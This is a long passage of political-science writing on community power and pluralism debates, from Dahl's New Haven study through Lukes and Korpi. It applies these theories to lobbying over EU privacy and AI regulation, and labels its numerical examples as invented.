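Domhoff mainly disputed the claim that wealth and social standing had separated. He had Dahl's interview transcripts, used with Dahl's permission, and archives that Dahl had not seen. He thought attendance at a debutante ball was a poor test of social standing, partly because nearly a third of the guests in 1958 and 1959 were Yale staff, who were unlikely to appear on a list of businessmen. He used membership of three private clubs instead, and found that 43 per cent of Dahl's 238 economic notables belonged to at least one of them, as did 24 of the 25 directors of the First New Haven National Bank.

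The dispute turned bitter over whom these clubs excluded. They did not admit Jews and admitted few Italian-Americans, so many small bankers and property owners on Dahl's economic list could never have qualified as social notables. According to Domhoff, Dahl replied in 1979 as though Domhoff himself had left these people out. Domhoff's point is sound, but it also supports Dahl. If successful Jewish and Italian businessmen had wealth but no access to the clubs, wealth and social standing were separate in their case.

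Domhoff's broader definition also made a larger overlap likely, because it took in about 1,350 families instead of 231. But even Dahl's lists indicate that the two resources were clearly connected. The 24 people on both lists were a tenth of the economic notables, far more than chance would produce when the social list held only 231 families in a city of that size. We cannot tell from the lists whether people who held both resources could get the decisions they wanted.

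Domhoff therefore re-examined the decisions. Most of the notables lived in the suburbs or used private schools and cared little about the education programmes Dahl had studied, but they were concerned about spending. A Board of Finance, whose members came overwhelmingly from business, recommended the tax rate and the budget. The elected aldermen could raise the tax rate but not lower it, and could cut the budget but not increase it. Domhoff concludes that business had a "hammerlock" on the schools. But the mayor appointed the board, so its members' control depended on him, unless business could also dictate his choices. On nominations, Domhoff argues that choosing a candidate is not a policy and that party leaders had to live in the city, which excluded most notables. Wolfinger answers a similar criticism by pointing out that about a third of the notables lived in the city and that the others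 owned property there.

Urban renewal is the most important case, because business had the most at stake. Dahl believed that Lee had created the programme after taking office in 1954 and then persuaded reluctant businessmen to support it. In a supplement to his re-study, Domhoff shows that planning had begun by 1941, when the City Plan Commission, chaired by a telephone company executive, hired Maurice Rotival, a French planner then teaching at Yale, to design a plan for the city. Chamber of Commerce leaders were the only group to take a close interest in it. A second report in 1943 proposed much of what the city later built.

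Domhoff and Dahl also disagree about why the programme was so large. By 1972 New Haven had received $1,018 in federal grants per resident, more than twice as much as Newark or Boston, the next highest. Dahl credited the skill of Lee and his staff. Domhoff credits Yale, and above all one of its trustees, Senator Prescott Bush, who sat on the Senate committee that dealt with urban renewal. Business support alone is a weak explanation, because businessmen in other cities also wanted to save their downtowns. Wolfinger reports that by the end of 1963, 14 years into the federal programme, 29 per cent of cities of 100,000 to 250,000 people had no project under way. A skilled mayor and a well-placed senator could each explain why New Haven did better, and a study of one city cannot separate their effects.

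The early plans undermine Dahl's account of who started urban renewal and show how much his answer depended on starting the story in the 1950s, but they do not establish that business ruled. Domhoff himself says that the mayor and his appointees controlled the programme almost completely by 1957, and that he searched hard for signs that senior Yale officials were worried about these problems in 1941 and found none. The interviews are similarly mixed. Harold Grabino, a lawyer at the city's redevelopment agency, told one of Dahl's assistants that the First New Haven National Bank's support was necessary for anything done in the town, which the assistant noted sounded like a quotation from Hunter. If Grabino was right, the bank had a veto, which is a great deal of power but less than the power to decide what the city would do.

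Inequalities in technology regulation are noncumulative only if the companies with the most money lack something else that lawmakers need. They do not seem to lack expertise, and Ruohonen finds that business groups are better connected to one another and to other organisations than privacy groups are. Money, expertise and connections therefore tend to go together. The exceptions may be public trust and the legitimacy that comes from speaking for citizens, so a pluralist account of privacy law has to rest largely on these.

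### Slack and collective action

Dahl illustrated slack, the political resources people have but don't normally use, with a case from New Haven. A developer wanted to put up prefabricated metal houses in a working-class part of the city. Residents who normally took no part in politics felt threatened, and used their votes and time to fight the plan. They organised, won over the city's politicians, stopped the plan and went back to their ordinary lives.

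Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why this may be rare. A person who joins a campaign gives up time or money but has almost no effect on whether it succeeds. If the campaign wins, people who didn't join benefit just as much. Not joining can therefore be rational for each person, even when all of them would gain from acting together. In small groups, one member's share of the gain may be large enough to justify acting alone.

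In a hypothetical example, a way of collecting data costs 100 million internet users €1 each per year and earns five companies €10 million each. The users lose €100 million in total and the companies gain €50 million. A lobbying campaign to keep the practice legal costs €2 million. Any one of the companies would profit from paying for the whole campaign, but no user would give up an afternoon to save €1. Only the companies organise, although the users together have twice as much at stake. New Haven's residents could organise more easily because they were few, knew one another, and lived next to where the houses were being built.

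Olson extended the argument in 1982 to what groups demand once they have organised. Paloheimo (1984), in *Pluralism, Corporatism and the Distributive Conflict in Developed Capitalist Countries*, sets it out with four quantities. A policy brings a group a benefit *b* and costs society *c*. The group has *n* members in a society of *N* people, and everyone bears an equal share of the cost. The group gains if:

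b > c × n/N

If *b* is €50 million and *c* is €100 million, a group that makes up 1 per cent of society bears €1 million of the cost and has a net gain of €49 million. A group that makes up 60 per cent bears €60 million and has a net loss of €10 million. Small groups can therefore profit from policies that make society poorer, while large groups have reason to oppose them. Olson called organisations whose interests are closely tied to those of the wider community "encompassing".

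Pluralists can answer that diffuse groups do sometimes organise. Some people campaign because they care about privacy as a right, foundations pay for staff, and one determined person can go to court on behalf of millions who do nothing. A strict reading of Olson would not lead one to expect a group like EDRi. But Ruohonen finds that business and civil society organisations differ little in their average resources and vastly in their total resources. Some privacy groups have overcome the problem of organising, but far more businesses have. Slack can protect people's interests in privacy or AI policy only if they notice the harm and have an easy way to act on it. Someone who never learns that an automated system rejected their job application, for example, has no reason to use it.

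New Haven also had residents who gained little from their slack resources. *Power in New Haven* points out that Dahl almost ignored the city's black residents, and cites a critic who found no black decision-maker between 1950 and 1957. Many of the important disputes of the early 1960s were about how the city treated black residents, including arguments over school busing and integrating housing estates. Severe riots followed later in the decade. People who had been provoked used the resources they had, but outside the channels through which pluralists expect grievances to reach politicians.

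### Politicians who anticipate voters

Very few people in New Haven had direct influence, so Dahl's case for democracy there depended heavily on what he called indirect influence. Most citizens had a moderate amount of it, because elected leaders kept voters' real or imagined preferences in mind when they chose policies. Wolfinger watched Mayor Lee and his closest aides at work and reports that Lee's next election was a constant concern. He also cites a study of a small town where the village board, to avoid facing a rival list of candidates, gave way whenever enough people backed a measure.

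A mayor can anticipate the reactions of investors as well as voters. The notables on the renewal committee never had to reject Lee's proposals, and critics suggested that he had proposed only what the notables would accept. Such anticipation can also keep an issue from ever reaching a decision, which Bachrach and Baratz called a nondecision. Wolfinger fairly replies that the committee's record was only one piece of Dahl's evidence, but the absence of rejections is consistent with either a weak committee or a very strong one.

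Dahl himself pointed out that leaders also shape what voters want, so a match between policy and public opinion may show that leaders persuaded the public. He thought it very difficult, and probably impossible at the time, to settle this with direct evidence. His partial answer was that when leaders disagree and compete for public support, citizens hear more than one side, and no single group of leaders can easily shape their views.

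This premise holds less easily in the EU than it did in New Haven. Voters directly elect only the Parliament, and Ruohonen notes that they may hold national parties responsible for what happens there rather than individual MEPs. An MEP who weakens a privacy law has little reason to fear voters unless they hear about it and know whom to blame. LobbyPlag briefly supplied both kinds of information by publishing which MEPs had tabled copied text. The electoral link is more direct in the United States, although Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page later found that average citizens had little independent influence on policy there.

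### Mills and the unified elite

C. Wright Mills rejected the pluralist conclusion in *The Power Elite* (1956). He argued that the heads of the largest corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch formed a small circle with similar backgrounds, moved between these institutions and made the most consequential decisions. He accepted that interest groups bargained in Congress, but placed that bargaining at a middle level of power. On this view, Dahl could study many disputes over schools and land and still miss the most powerful people.

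In his 1958 critique of such theories, Dahl proposed that a researcher should first say exactly who belongs to the elite, then find a fair sample of important decisions on which the elite's preferences conflict with those of other groups, and finally check whether the elite regularly wins. To apply this test to AI policy, a researcher would have to list the companies and officials before knowing the results, then find a set of laws on which they agreed with one another and faced real opposition. Companies that want different things from the same law would fail the test at the first step.

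The test guards well against theories that explain every outcome after the fact, but it can detect only an elite that faces open opposition. Ruohonen draws a narrower lesson from Mills, that industry and the Commission are less able to check each other when they depend on each other. This can weaken democratic accountability even if companies are divided among themselves.

### Pluralism I and Pluralism II

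Events in the 1960s and 1970s cast doubt on the theory. Dahl had thought that shared basic beliefs limited conflict among New Haven's main groups, but Stone and Whelan's *Through A Glass Darkly* lists this consensus among his untested assumptions. He had also treated politics as largely independent of the economy. After New York City ran out of money in 1975 and a Financial Control Board took charge of its debts, it became difficult to describe business leaders as one minor group among many. Even Lee's success had depended on investors. *Power in New Haven* cites a report that the rebuilding of the city centre seemed likely to fail in the mid-1960s until he persuaded Macy's department store to open a branch.

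Dahl changed his mind about a good deal of this, as did Charles Lindblom, his Yale colleague and co-author. In their earlier theory, which Manley calls Pluralism I, many elites competed, different elites led on different issues, and most people had some resources. In Pluralism II, which they developed from 1976, they called for major structural reforms and a redistribution of wealth, and wrote that businessmen play a role in politics "qualitatively different from that of any interest group". Lindblom later developed this idea as the privileged position of business. In 1982 Dahl listed four defects of pluralist systems: they may stabilise injustice, deform civic consciousness, distort the public agenda, and let private organisations take over public functions.

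Manley, who preferred an analysis based on class, thought Pluralism II inconsistent because Dahl and Lindblom deplored the system's results while still defending the slow, incremental politics that, in his view, produced them. As he conceded, pluralism is not false merely because they came to dislike those results. A country can have many independent organisations and very unequal outcomes. The admission about business is a more serious problem for pluralism, because if one group has a kind of influence that no other group can acquire, inequalities are no longer noncumulative in the way the New Haven argument requires. A pluralist can still say that business loses on some issues, but then has to explain when and why.

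### Corporatism and elite pluralism

Political scientists have two other standard models of how groups deal with the state, corporatism and elite pluralism. In corporatism, a few large organisations bargain with the government and with one another on behalf of everyone in their field, as national unions and employers' associations do over wages in some European countries. The table below draws on Philippe Schmitter's definitions of pluralism and corporatism, as quoted by Paloheimo. In elite pluralism, many groups compete, but only a selected few, mostly large companies, have regular access to officials. Ruohonen takes the term "elite pluralism" from David Coen's 1998 work on business and the European Commission.

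| | Pluralism | Elite pluralism | Corporatism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | Any number, in competition | Many, but a few insiders | A limited number, each with a monopoly in its field |
| Membership | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| The state's role | Leaves groups to organise themselves | Chooses whom to consult regularly | Licenses groups and sets conditions in return |

Corporatism offers one solution to Olson's problem. When a union represents most of a country's workers, its members bear much of any damage its demands do to the economy, so it has reason to moderate its demands. Paloheimo compared 18 developed countries and found that labour disputes were less common where organisations were this broad.

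Ruohonen gives several reasons why privacy politics does not fit this model. Nobody can bargain collectively over other people's privacy the way unions bargain over their members' wages. The field also includes campaign groups, technology companies, internet service providers, standards bodies, academics and individual engineers. None of them has a licence to speak for the rest, and no pair of organisations corresponds to a union federation and an employers' association. These actors' demands still pass through parties and elected institutions, as pluralists would expect. Ruohonen calls this almost a textbook case of pluralism, but insists that some of the actors have far more power than others.

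His description of Brussels, where officials depend on companies for technical knowledge, is closer to elite pluralism. The holiday-let association that could not get a meeting with Margrethe Vestager was free to organise and to respond to the consultation, as pluralism requires, but it did not have Google's access. To show that unequal access also determines outcomes, researchers would need to find that groups with regular access get more of what they want than groups without it, when their requests are equally difficult to grant.

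AI policy looks corporatist in one respect. CEN and CENELEC carry out part of the work of government by writing the technical standards for the AI Act, a role that Paloheimo lists as typical of corporatism. But companies join standards committees voluntarily, and the committees do not represent people assessed by AI systems the way a union represents its members. Job and loan applicants are represented in the bargaining only if a campaign group finds the money and engineers to take part.

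## Power over the agenda and over beliefs

Dahl studied power in New Haven by finding disputes and seeing who won them. His critics objected that people can also use power to stop a dispute from starting. If a company keeps a complaint from reaching a committee, a researcher who looks only at the committee's decisions may mistake the lack of a dispute for agreement.

The main idea behind this objection comes from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. In *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), he argued that any way of organising politics favours some conflicts and suppresses others: "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." He called this the mobilisation of bias. The bias lies in ordinary rules and shared assumptions, so nobody has to intend it. The US Senate's 60-vote rule, for example, helps whoever wants to prevent change on almost any subject.

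Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used this idea to criticize Dahl in "Two Faces of Power" (1962), which Baldwin reports was the most cited article that the *American Political Science Review* published between 1945 and 2005. The first face of power is success in open decisions, and the second is the ability to confine decisions to "safe" issues. Their "Decisions and Nondecisions" (1963) described how values, rules and existing power relations can produce a nondecision by preventing a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. They distinguished this from deciding not to act, so a committee that debates a bill and shelves it has made a decision.

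Their example came from Springdale, a small American town that Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman had studied. The school administrators there had grievances but kept quiet about them. Rural values dominated the town, it settled issues by unanimous vote, and few of its leaders were professionals, so the administrators expected to lose. Nobody had to decide anything against them. (Korpi later explained this kind of silence by the unequal resources of the two sides.)

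Bachrach and Baratz assumed that people whose concerns are kept off the agenda know what they want. They presumed that people accepted the existing arrangements if a researcher could find no grievance, open or hidden. Lukes (1974), in *Power*, rejected that presumption because he thought the most effective use of power was to prevent conflict by shaping what people want, through the media, control of information or upbringing. He called this the third dimension of power, after open decisions and control of the agenda. Lukes defined power as A affecting B in a way contrary to B's interests. In the third dimension, these are B's "real" interests, meaning what B would choose if free of A's power. B may feel no grievance when A acts against them.

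### Telling them apart

Suppose that a company sells software for ranking job applicants, and that it wrongly rejects many qualified older people. They would benefit from a legal right to know why they were rejected, but no such right exists. Power could explain its absence in four ways:

| | What happens | What a researcher could find |
|---|---|---|
| Open decision | A legislator proposes the right, the company lobbies against it, and a committee votes it down | The bill, the lobbying and the vote |
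| Mobilisation of bias | The committee hears only complainants who can explain how the software works, which only the company can do | The rule, and who gains from it across many issues |
| Nondecision | Applicants complain to an advice centre, which drops the matter because it expects the rule to defeat them | The complaints, and the centre's reasons for dropping them |
| Shaping of wants | The company has persuaded applicants that the ranking measures merit, so nobody complains | No complaints, but perhaps signs that applicants would object if they knew how the ranking worked |

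The committee's rule produces a nondecision only when it stops an actual complaint. Shaping the applicants' wants is different because it leaves them with no complaint to stop. If they fully understood the software and still thought it fair, their silence would be real agreement.

### Dirty air in two steel cities

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes describes in detail, is the standard attempt to find evidence of such power. Crenson compared Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted against pollution in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, while East Chicago had several steel companies.

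Crenson found that US Steel's reputation for power kept pollution off Gary's agenda for years. People anticipated how the company would react, so it seldom had to act. One campaigner recalled that the company's executives would agree that pollution was terrible, pat you on the head and never take a position. He thought an open fight might have achieved something. When the threat of federal or state action forced the issue onto the agenda, the company influenced the content of the new rules, again without acting.

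Gary's strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked, might also explain the delay. Crenson therefore analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. Strong parties usually held the issue back too, because clean air gave them no specific favours to hand out. But where industry had that reputation, a strong party made pollution more likely to become an issue, because the party could use it to bargain with industry. If this is right, Gary's party should have helped the campaigners, so US Steel is the more likely cause of the delay.

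Crenson also found that cities preoccupied with industrial development tended to ignore air pollution. If one issue can crowd out another, issue areas are less separate than Dahl took them to be in New Haven, and a study of only the issues that reached a decision will miss part of the reason others did not.

Lukes thought that any claim about hidden power needs evidence of what people would otherwise have done and how someone prevented it. East Chicago gives some idea of what Gary might have done without a dominant company, and US Steel's reputation is what prevented it. The argument is weakest on jobs, since Lukes, as Baldwin observes, repeatedly assumes that cleaner air would not have caused unemployment. Lukes accepted in 2005 that people have several conflicting interests, and residents who feared losing their jobs may have preferred the dirty air. If so, US Steel would still have had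 power over their options, but it need not have shaped their beliefs.

### Can anyone study what did not happen?

Nelson Polsby, another leading pluralist, objected that for every event there are infinitely many others that did not occur. He thought outside observers would pick the nonevents that suited their theories. He would accept only outcomes that many people in a community had wanted and not got, and he believed Dahl's method could usually detect those if people had openly pursued them.

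Merelman (1968), in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power*, accused Bachrach and Baratz of defending the old theory of a ruling elite and called them "neo-elitists". The label is a little unfair, since they also wrote that the mobilisation of bias can benefit a majority. Merelman was more convincing on reputation, arguing that past and present demonstrations of power are the least fallible guide to what others anticipate. By this standard, a researcher in Gary should look for the earlier occasions when US Steel earned its reputation.

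The most damaging criticism came from Wolfinger, who showed how broadly the concept of a nondecision could be applied. In their 1970 book *Power and Poverty*, Bachrach and Baratz redefined a nondecision as a decision that thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger noted that this seems to cover every case in which the decision-maker wins. Bachrach and Baratz's study of Baltimore counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions. It even counted a business association's support for racial integration, because that support helped to divide middle-class from militant black residents. If opposite actions all count as evidence for a theory, it is hard to imagine what could count against it.

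In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) added that the concept of nondecisions mixes up covert control with the mobilisation of bias. He was right to separate them, because they need different evidence. A researcher who alleges covert control has to show that someone meant to keep an issue down, while a biased rule may have had no such purpose. Debnam also thought that ordinary research on decisions could handle whatever was useful in the concept. Bachrach and Baratz (1975) replied in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* that he contradicted himself by saying that such research could observe these acts while also calling them unobservable nonevents.

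Bachrach and Baratz's better answer, from 1963, is that researchers can observe a grievance and the rules that hold it back, even though they cannot observe the nondecision itself. Surveys and complaint records can reveal grievances, and abandoned bills often leave drafts and witnesses. This evidence meets Polsby's condition that the demand come from people in the community rather than from the observer. Researchers can also compare a place with similar ones where the same demand became an issue, as Crenson did, and even Wolfinger cited a suggestion that comparison might identify nonevents. Wolfinger complained, with some justice, that Bachrach and Baratz had surveyed Baltimore's residents and then barely used the results, but a better study could avoid that fault.

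Claims about real interests are much harder to test. Polsby pointed out that an observer who assigns interests to a class can accuse any member who disagrees of "false class consciousness". Wolfinger argued that when people fail to act as a theory of their interests predicts, either someone has used power over them or the theory is wrong, and we cannot tell which.

Lukes suggested watching what people do when pressure on them eases or a way out appears. For example, groups at the bottom of India's caste system, then known as Untouchables, converted in large numbers at various times to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which promised equality. Outsiders had often assumed that the lower castes accepted the system. A similar test in privacy policy would give people a simple, free way to refuse online tracking and count how many use it. A high number would suggest that their earlier silence was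 not consent, but it would not show that a company had caused it.

Lukes also required that whoever had the power could have acted differently and could have found out the consequences. A drug company that does not discover that its product is dangerous meets the second condition if it could have checked. Cigarette companies did not meet it before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. A software company could be responsible for a harm it never intended, but only if it could have discovered the harm.

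### Two withdrawn EU proposals

On 11 February 2025 the European Commission adopted a work programme that listed the proposed ePrivacy Regulation and AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. The Commission had proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI systems win compensation. It would have let courts order AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that the provider's fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial intelligence liability directive* (2025).

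The Commission gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason for dropping the directive and promised to consider another proposal or approach, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025). It gave the same reason for dropping the ePrivacy proposal, and added that newer technology and legislation had made it outdated. Parliament and the Council had by then negotiated for eight years without success, according to PPC Land's *EU scraps privacy and AI liability rules as Commission unveils 2025 work plan* (2025).

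It is less clear who pressed for the withdrawals, since the Commission's stated reasons do not identify anyone. EDRi's accusation against advertising companies, telecoms companies and some member states concerns only ePrivacy, and they could have caused the deadlock without asking the Commission to withdraw the proposal. In a speech in Paris the day before the announcement, US Vice President JD Vance criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" (eWeek, 2025). The speech is unlikely to have changed a work programme announced a day later, although similar pressure may have begun sooner. Letters to the Commission, records of its meetings and governments' positions in the Council would be stronger evidence.

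Under the 1963 definition, neither withdrawal was a nondecision. The demands had already become formal proposals, and the Commission openly chose to withdraw them. It announced that it intended to do so within six months, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission announces intention to withdraw AI Liability Directive and ePrivacy Regulation* (2025), so opponents had time to object. Axel Voss, a German MEP, publicly attacked the decision to withdraw the AI Liability Directive. The 1970 definition might cover both withdrawals, but only because it is broad enough to include almost any defeat.

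The rules still favoured those who wanted no new law. Hunton's *European Commission withdraws ePrivacy Regulation and AI Liability Directive proposals* (2025) explains that the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 stays in force. Anyone who preferred it to the new proposal therefore gained from eight years of disagreement without having to win a vote. Parliament could not reintroduce either text itself. Taylor Wessing's *European Commission sets out plans* (2025) reported that Parliament hoped to cover similar ground to the AI directive in a software liability law, but MEPs would need the Commission to propose one. Both subjects were still under discussion, however, since the law firm also expected separate proposals on cookies and digital advertising.

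Agenda power is more plausible in the case of the AI directive, because the Commission withdrew it after less than two and a half years on the forecast that no deal was in sight. The law firm Reed Smith, in *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg* (2025), agreed with that forecast and thought existing liability rules were sufficient. If most governments would have rejected the directive anyway, lobbying the Commission to withdraw it changed little, and the lobbyists' power by Dahl's measure would be close to zero. But if enough governments were still open to persuasion, the withdrawal spared them from having to take a position, and anyone who had persuaded the Commission to withdraw the directive had considerable power over the agenda.

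### How officials come to see a problem

Companies can also influence policy before there is a proposal to withdraw, by shaping what officials think the problem is. In *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, the sociologist Wendy Li (2023) studied how this happened with the rules on digital trade in international trade agreements. Li used an ethnographic case study, which relies on close study of the people involved, to explain how regulatory capture comes about. Regulatory capture usually means that regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public.

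According to Li, public officials began with no agenda for data and digital trade. Lobbyists became part of the networks in which officials made policy, and broadened the idea of the public interest to include their companies' interests. Officials came to agree with them without bribery or coercion. Because some facts came to seem like common sense while others went unnoticed, she sees the apparent consensus as a sign of capture.

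The position mattered because the United States later promoted it at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The American proposal would have spared technology companies from dealing with many different national data laws, including requirements to store or analyse data locally, according to a newspaper article quoted in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research from Wendy Li Featured in New York Times Op-Ed* (2023). A privacy campaigner who studied only domestic privacy bills would have missed this restriction on what those bills could contain.

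Li's study gives stronger evidence of how companies influenced officials than of what officials would have done otherwise. If officials had no view at the start, the companies did more than supply words for an existing position. But trade officials often favour removing barriers, and those in a country with large technology exports might have reached the same position by themselves. A comparison with governments that had less contact with these companies would help test this. In late 2023 the US trade representative, Katherine Tai, told the WTO that the United States no longer supported the proposal. Her reversal shows that officials could see the issue differently, but not that companies had created the earlier view.

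Whether this was power at all depends partly on the definition. Bachrach and Baratz imagined a soldier who stops at a sentry's order because he believes in obeying sentries, and not because of the sentry's gun. They called this authority rather than power. They would say the same of officials who found the companies' reasons sound, but would call it manipulation if the officials did not realise that anyone was asking them for anything. Lukes could not decide whether rational persuasion is power, because the persuader changes what people do but they freely accept the reasons. It would therefore help to know whether the officials had also heard from privacy groups and unions. If they had and still sided with the companies, persuasion would be a fair description. Agreement reached after hearing almost only from companies would be much weaker evidence that the policy served the public.

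## Power resources theory: what actors hold before they act

The school administrators of Springdale kept quiet because they expected to lose. Walter Korpi, a Swedish sociologist, built a theory around expectations like theirs. He argued that people compare their resources with the other side's before deciding whether to fight, so unequal resources can settle a question before anyone acts. Korpi and others used this idea to explain strikes and then welfare states. Arnholtz and Refslund (2025) report in *Power resources in contemporary employment relations* that it has recently had a strong revival, including in research on platform work.

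*Conflict, Power and Relative Deprivation* (Korpi, 1974) defines power resources as the properties of an actor that enable it to reward or punish another. An employer's capital is a power resource because the employer can use it to pay wages or withhold them. A union's membership is one because the members can stop work together. Power resources are close to what Dahl called the base of power, but Dahl thought a base had no effect until someone used it, while Korpi thought other people start adjusting to it as soon as they know about it.

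### Capital and labour

In Korpi's account, power resources differ in quantity, in scarcity, in how central they are to other people's lives, in how easily one actor can concentrate them, in what they cost to use, and in how readily their owner can convert them into other resources. He was most interested in capital and labour power, meaning people's ability to work, including their skills. The two compare roughly as follows:

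| | Capital | Labour power |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | One owner can accumulate almost any amount | One person has only one person's time and skills |
| Scarcity | Few people have much of it | Most adults have some |
| Centrality | Other people's wages depend on it | One worker is usually replaceable, but a whole workforce is not |
| Concentration | Easy | Difficult |
| Cost of use | Often low | High, since strikers lose their wages and may lose their jobs |
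| Convertibility | Buys lawyers, research, advertising and much else | Useful mainly in particular jobs |

Refslund and Arnholtz (2022), in *Power resource theory revisited*, quote a 1978 book in which Korpi called capital a unique resource because it is easy to concentrate, mobilise and transform, and has many uses. Korpi (2006), in *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States*, explained that capital is easier to concentrate than labour because owners can transfer it to someone else, while people cannot part with their own skills. For example, the savings of a thousand people can end up in one company's account.

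Workers have little power unless they organise. An employer can dismiss a worker without consulting other employers, but a worker who strikes alone achieves little. Olson's free-rider problem, which Korpi acknowledged, makes it harder for workers to organise, because each worker gains from a union's success whether or not they join.

Workers also have votes, and each person has only one, whereas in a market people with more money have more say. *Power Resources Theory* (Campillo and Sola, 2020) describes how workers gain when they can move a dispute over income from the workplace into politics. Doing so requires a party as well as a union, and Korpi treated the two as wings of one labour movement.

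A pluralist could agree so far, since Dahl also thought that votes could offset money, but Korpi disagreed about how much. He wrote that under capitalism "the working class is a subordinated class in relation to capital", and that organisation could reduce this disadvantage without removing it. The reduction varies by country and period, and Korpi used this variation to explain why countries with similar economies have such different social policies.

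### Why a weak side may not fight

Korpi's model of conflict begins with two parties that deal with each other regularly, such as an employer and its workers. They exchange work for pay at a going rate, and each has its own idea of a fair rate. A party that thinks the going rate is unfair can bargain, put up with it, leave, or punish the other side in the hope of changing the rate. Korpi saw punishment as a continuation of bargaining.

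Korpi assumed that people are purposive, meaning that they act to achieve goals and consider the likely results. Before starting a conflict, they compare their resources with their opponent's and estimate their chances of success. Whether they act depends on this estimate and on how much they want the change. In his 1978 book, Korpi multiplied the two, so a party that sees no chance of success will do nothing, however much it wants the change.

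Open conflict also requires an opponent who resists. A much stronger side is willing to fight, but the weaker side seldom gives it a reason to. Korpi therefore expected open conflict to be rare between very unequal parties and more likely as the gap in power between them narrows.

This contradicted a popular theory of unrest. Ted Gurr, an American political scientist, argued that people turn to violence when they get much less than they think they deserve, a condition known as relative deprivation. Korpi replied that the cause of the deprivation matters. People whose lives are getting worse are often losing resources too, so they have more reason to fight but less chance of winning. People whose lives have improved for years usually have growing resources as well as rising hopes, and they are much more likely to fight if the improvement suddenly reverses. As evidence, he noted that strikes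 in several countries are more common in booms than when unemployment is high, although workers suffer more in a slump.

If Korpi is right, a quiet workforce may be content or may see no point in protesting. Workers who have given up on higher pay may also come to think their low pay fair after enough years. Korpi assumed that people base their expectations on the terms they have experienced, and that the stronger side encourages them to see those terms as legitimate. Lukes would call this shaping of beliefs the third dimension of power. Korpi traced it to resources, which are easier to observe than the origins of a belief.

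### An invented example: the interview recordings

Suppose that a government plans to let employers keep video recordings of job interviews for ten years. All the numbers here are invented. A campaign group values stopping the rule at €500,000, and a campaign would cost it €60,000. The group will contest the rule if its chance of winning, *p*, satisfies:

p × €500,000 > €60,000

It therefore needs a chance above 0.12. The employers' association values the rule at €2 million, and defending it would cost €300,000. The association will resist if its own chance, 1 − *p*, is above 0.15, so it will give way if *p* is 0.85 or more. The balance of resources determines *p*:

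| Group's chance (*p*) | Campaign group | Employers' association | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Stays quiet, since €25,000 is less than €60,000 | Would resist | The rule passes without a dispute |
| 0.40 | Contests, since €200,000 is more than €60,000 | Resists | An open fight |
| 0.90 | Contests, since €450,000 is more than €60,000 | Gives way | The government drops the rule after little or no fight |

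When *p* is 0.05, the employers' resources protect the rule even though the employers have spent nothing and may not know that the group exists. A study of open disputes would miss this effect, as would Dahl's original measure of power. His 1976 version, which is based on what an actor wants, could detect it.

The group would be just as quiet if it thought the rule was fair, because stopping the rule would be worth nothing to it and no value of *p* would make it act. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs to see what happens when the group's chances or costs change. Suppose a new law lets the group file a complaint for €5,000, so that it now needs only a 0.01 chance of success to act. A group that opposes the rule but has only a 0.05 chance of stopping it would file, while a group that thinks the rule is fair would not. Cheaper procedures can therefore reveal conflicts that already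 existed.

The example depends on the group knowing roughly how strong its opponent is. Korpi assumed that parties usually judge the difference in resources correctly. This is plausible for a union that bargains with the same employer every year, but less so for a small campaign group facing an industry for the first time.

### Strikes in Sweden

Korpi's main historical evidence came from Sweden, which had some of the highest levels of industrial conflict in the West early in the twentieth century and became known for industrial peace after the Second World War. Many social scientists of the time believed that conflict declines as industrial societies mature. Korpi (1977) called this view "pluralistic industrialism" in *Industrial Relations and Industrial Conflict*. It holds that many groups share power, that collective bargaining gives them an orderly way to settle disputes, and that industrial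 conflict separates from politics.

Sweden had the bargaining institutions long before it had the peace. In 1906 the employers' confederation, SAF, recognised workers' right to join unions, and the trade union confederation, LO, accepted management's right to run the workplace. Parliament provided for mediation in the same year, and a Labour Court followed in 1928. By the 1910s, industry-wide contracts or agreements derived from them covered two-thirds of LO's members. Conflict nevertheless stayed high until the mid-1930s, apart from a lull in the 1910s. These are some of Korpi's figures, as yearly averages:

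| Period | Stoppages | Workers involved | Working days lost | Male industrial workers in unions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905–09 | 246 | 83,400 | 3.4 million | 35% |
| 1910–14 | 105 | 11,600 | 0.4 million | 25% |
| 1920–24 | 338 | 78,300 | 4.5 million | 48% |
| 1930–34 | 176 | 31,500 | 2.2 million | 67% |
| 1935–39 | 71 | 16,500 | 0.7 million | 75% |
| 1945–49 | 92 | 39,700 | 2.3 million | 87% |
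| 1955–59 | 15 | 1,700 | 0.1 million | 95% |
| 1970–74 | 105 | 25,800 | 0.2 million | 95% |

Korpi attributed the lasting decline to a change of government. The Social Democrats took office in 1932 and won the Agrarian Party's support for a programme against unemployment in return for help to farmers. In the 1936 and 1938 elections, the socialist parties together won well over half the vote. Unions could now pursue jobs and welfare through the government, and employers could no longer count on the state's goodwill when they locked workers out to force them to accept terms. In 1938 the finance minister, Ernst Wigforss, told businessmen that neither side could expect the other to surrender in the foreseeable future. LO and SAF signed their Main Agreement that year. The agreement mostly codified existing practice, so Korpi treated it as a symbol of the new relationship rather than the cause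 of the peace.

Industrial conflict can also be low for very different reasons. Sweden had about as little of it in 1910–14 as in 1935–39, but in 1909 LO had lost a general strike and half its members. Workers rarely struck in the first period because they had been defeated, and in the second because they had a government that could get them some of what they wanted. Union membership and election results show this difference, which is not visible in strike figures alone.

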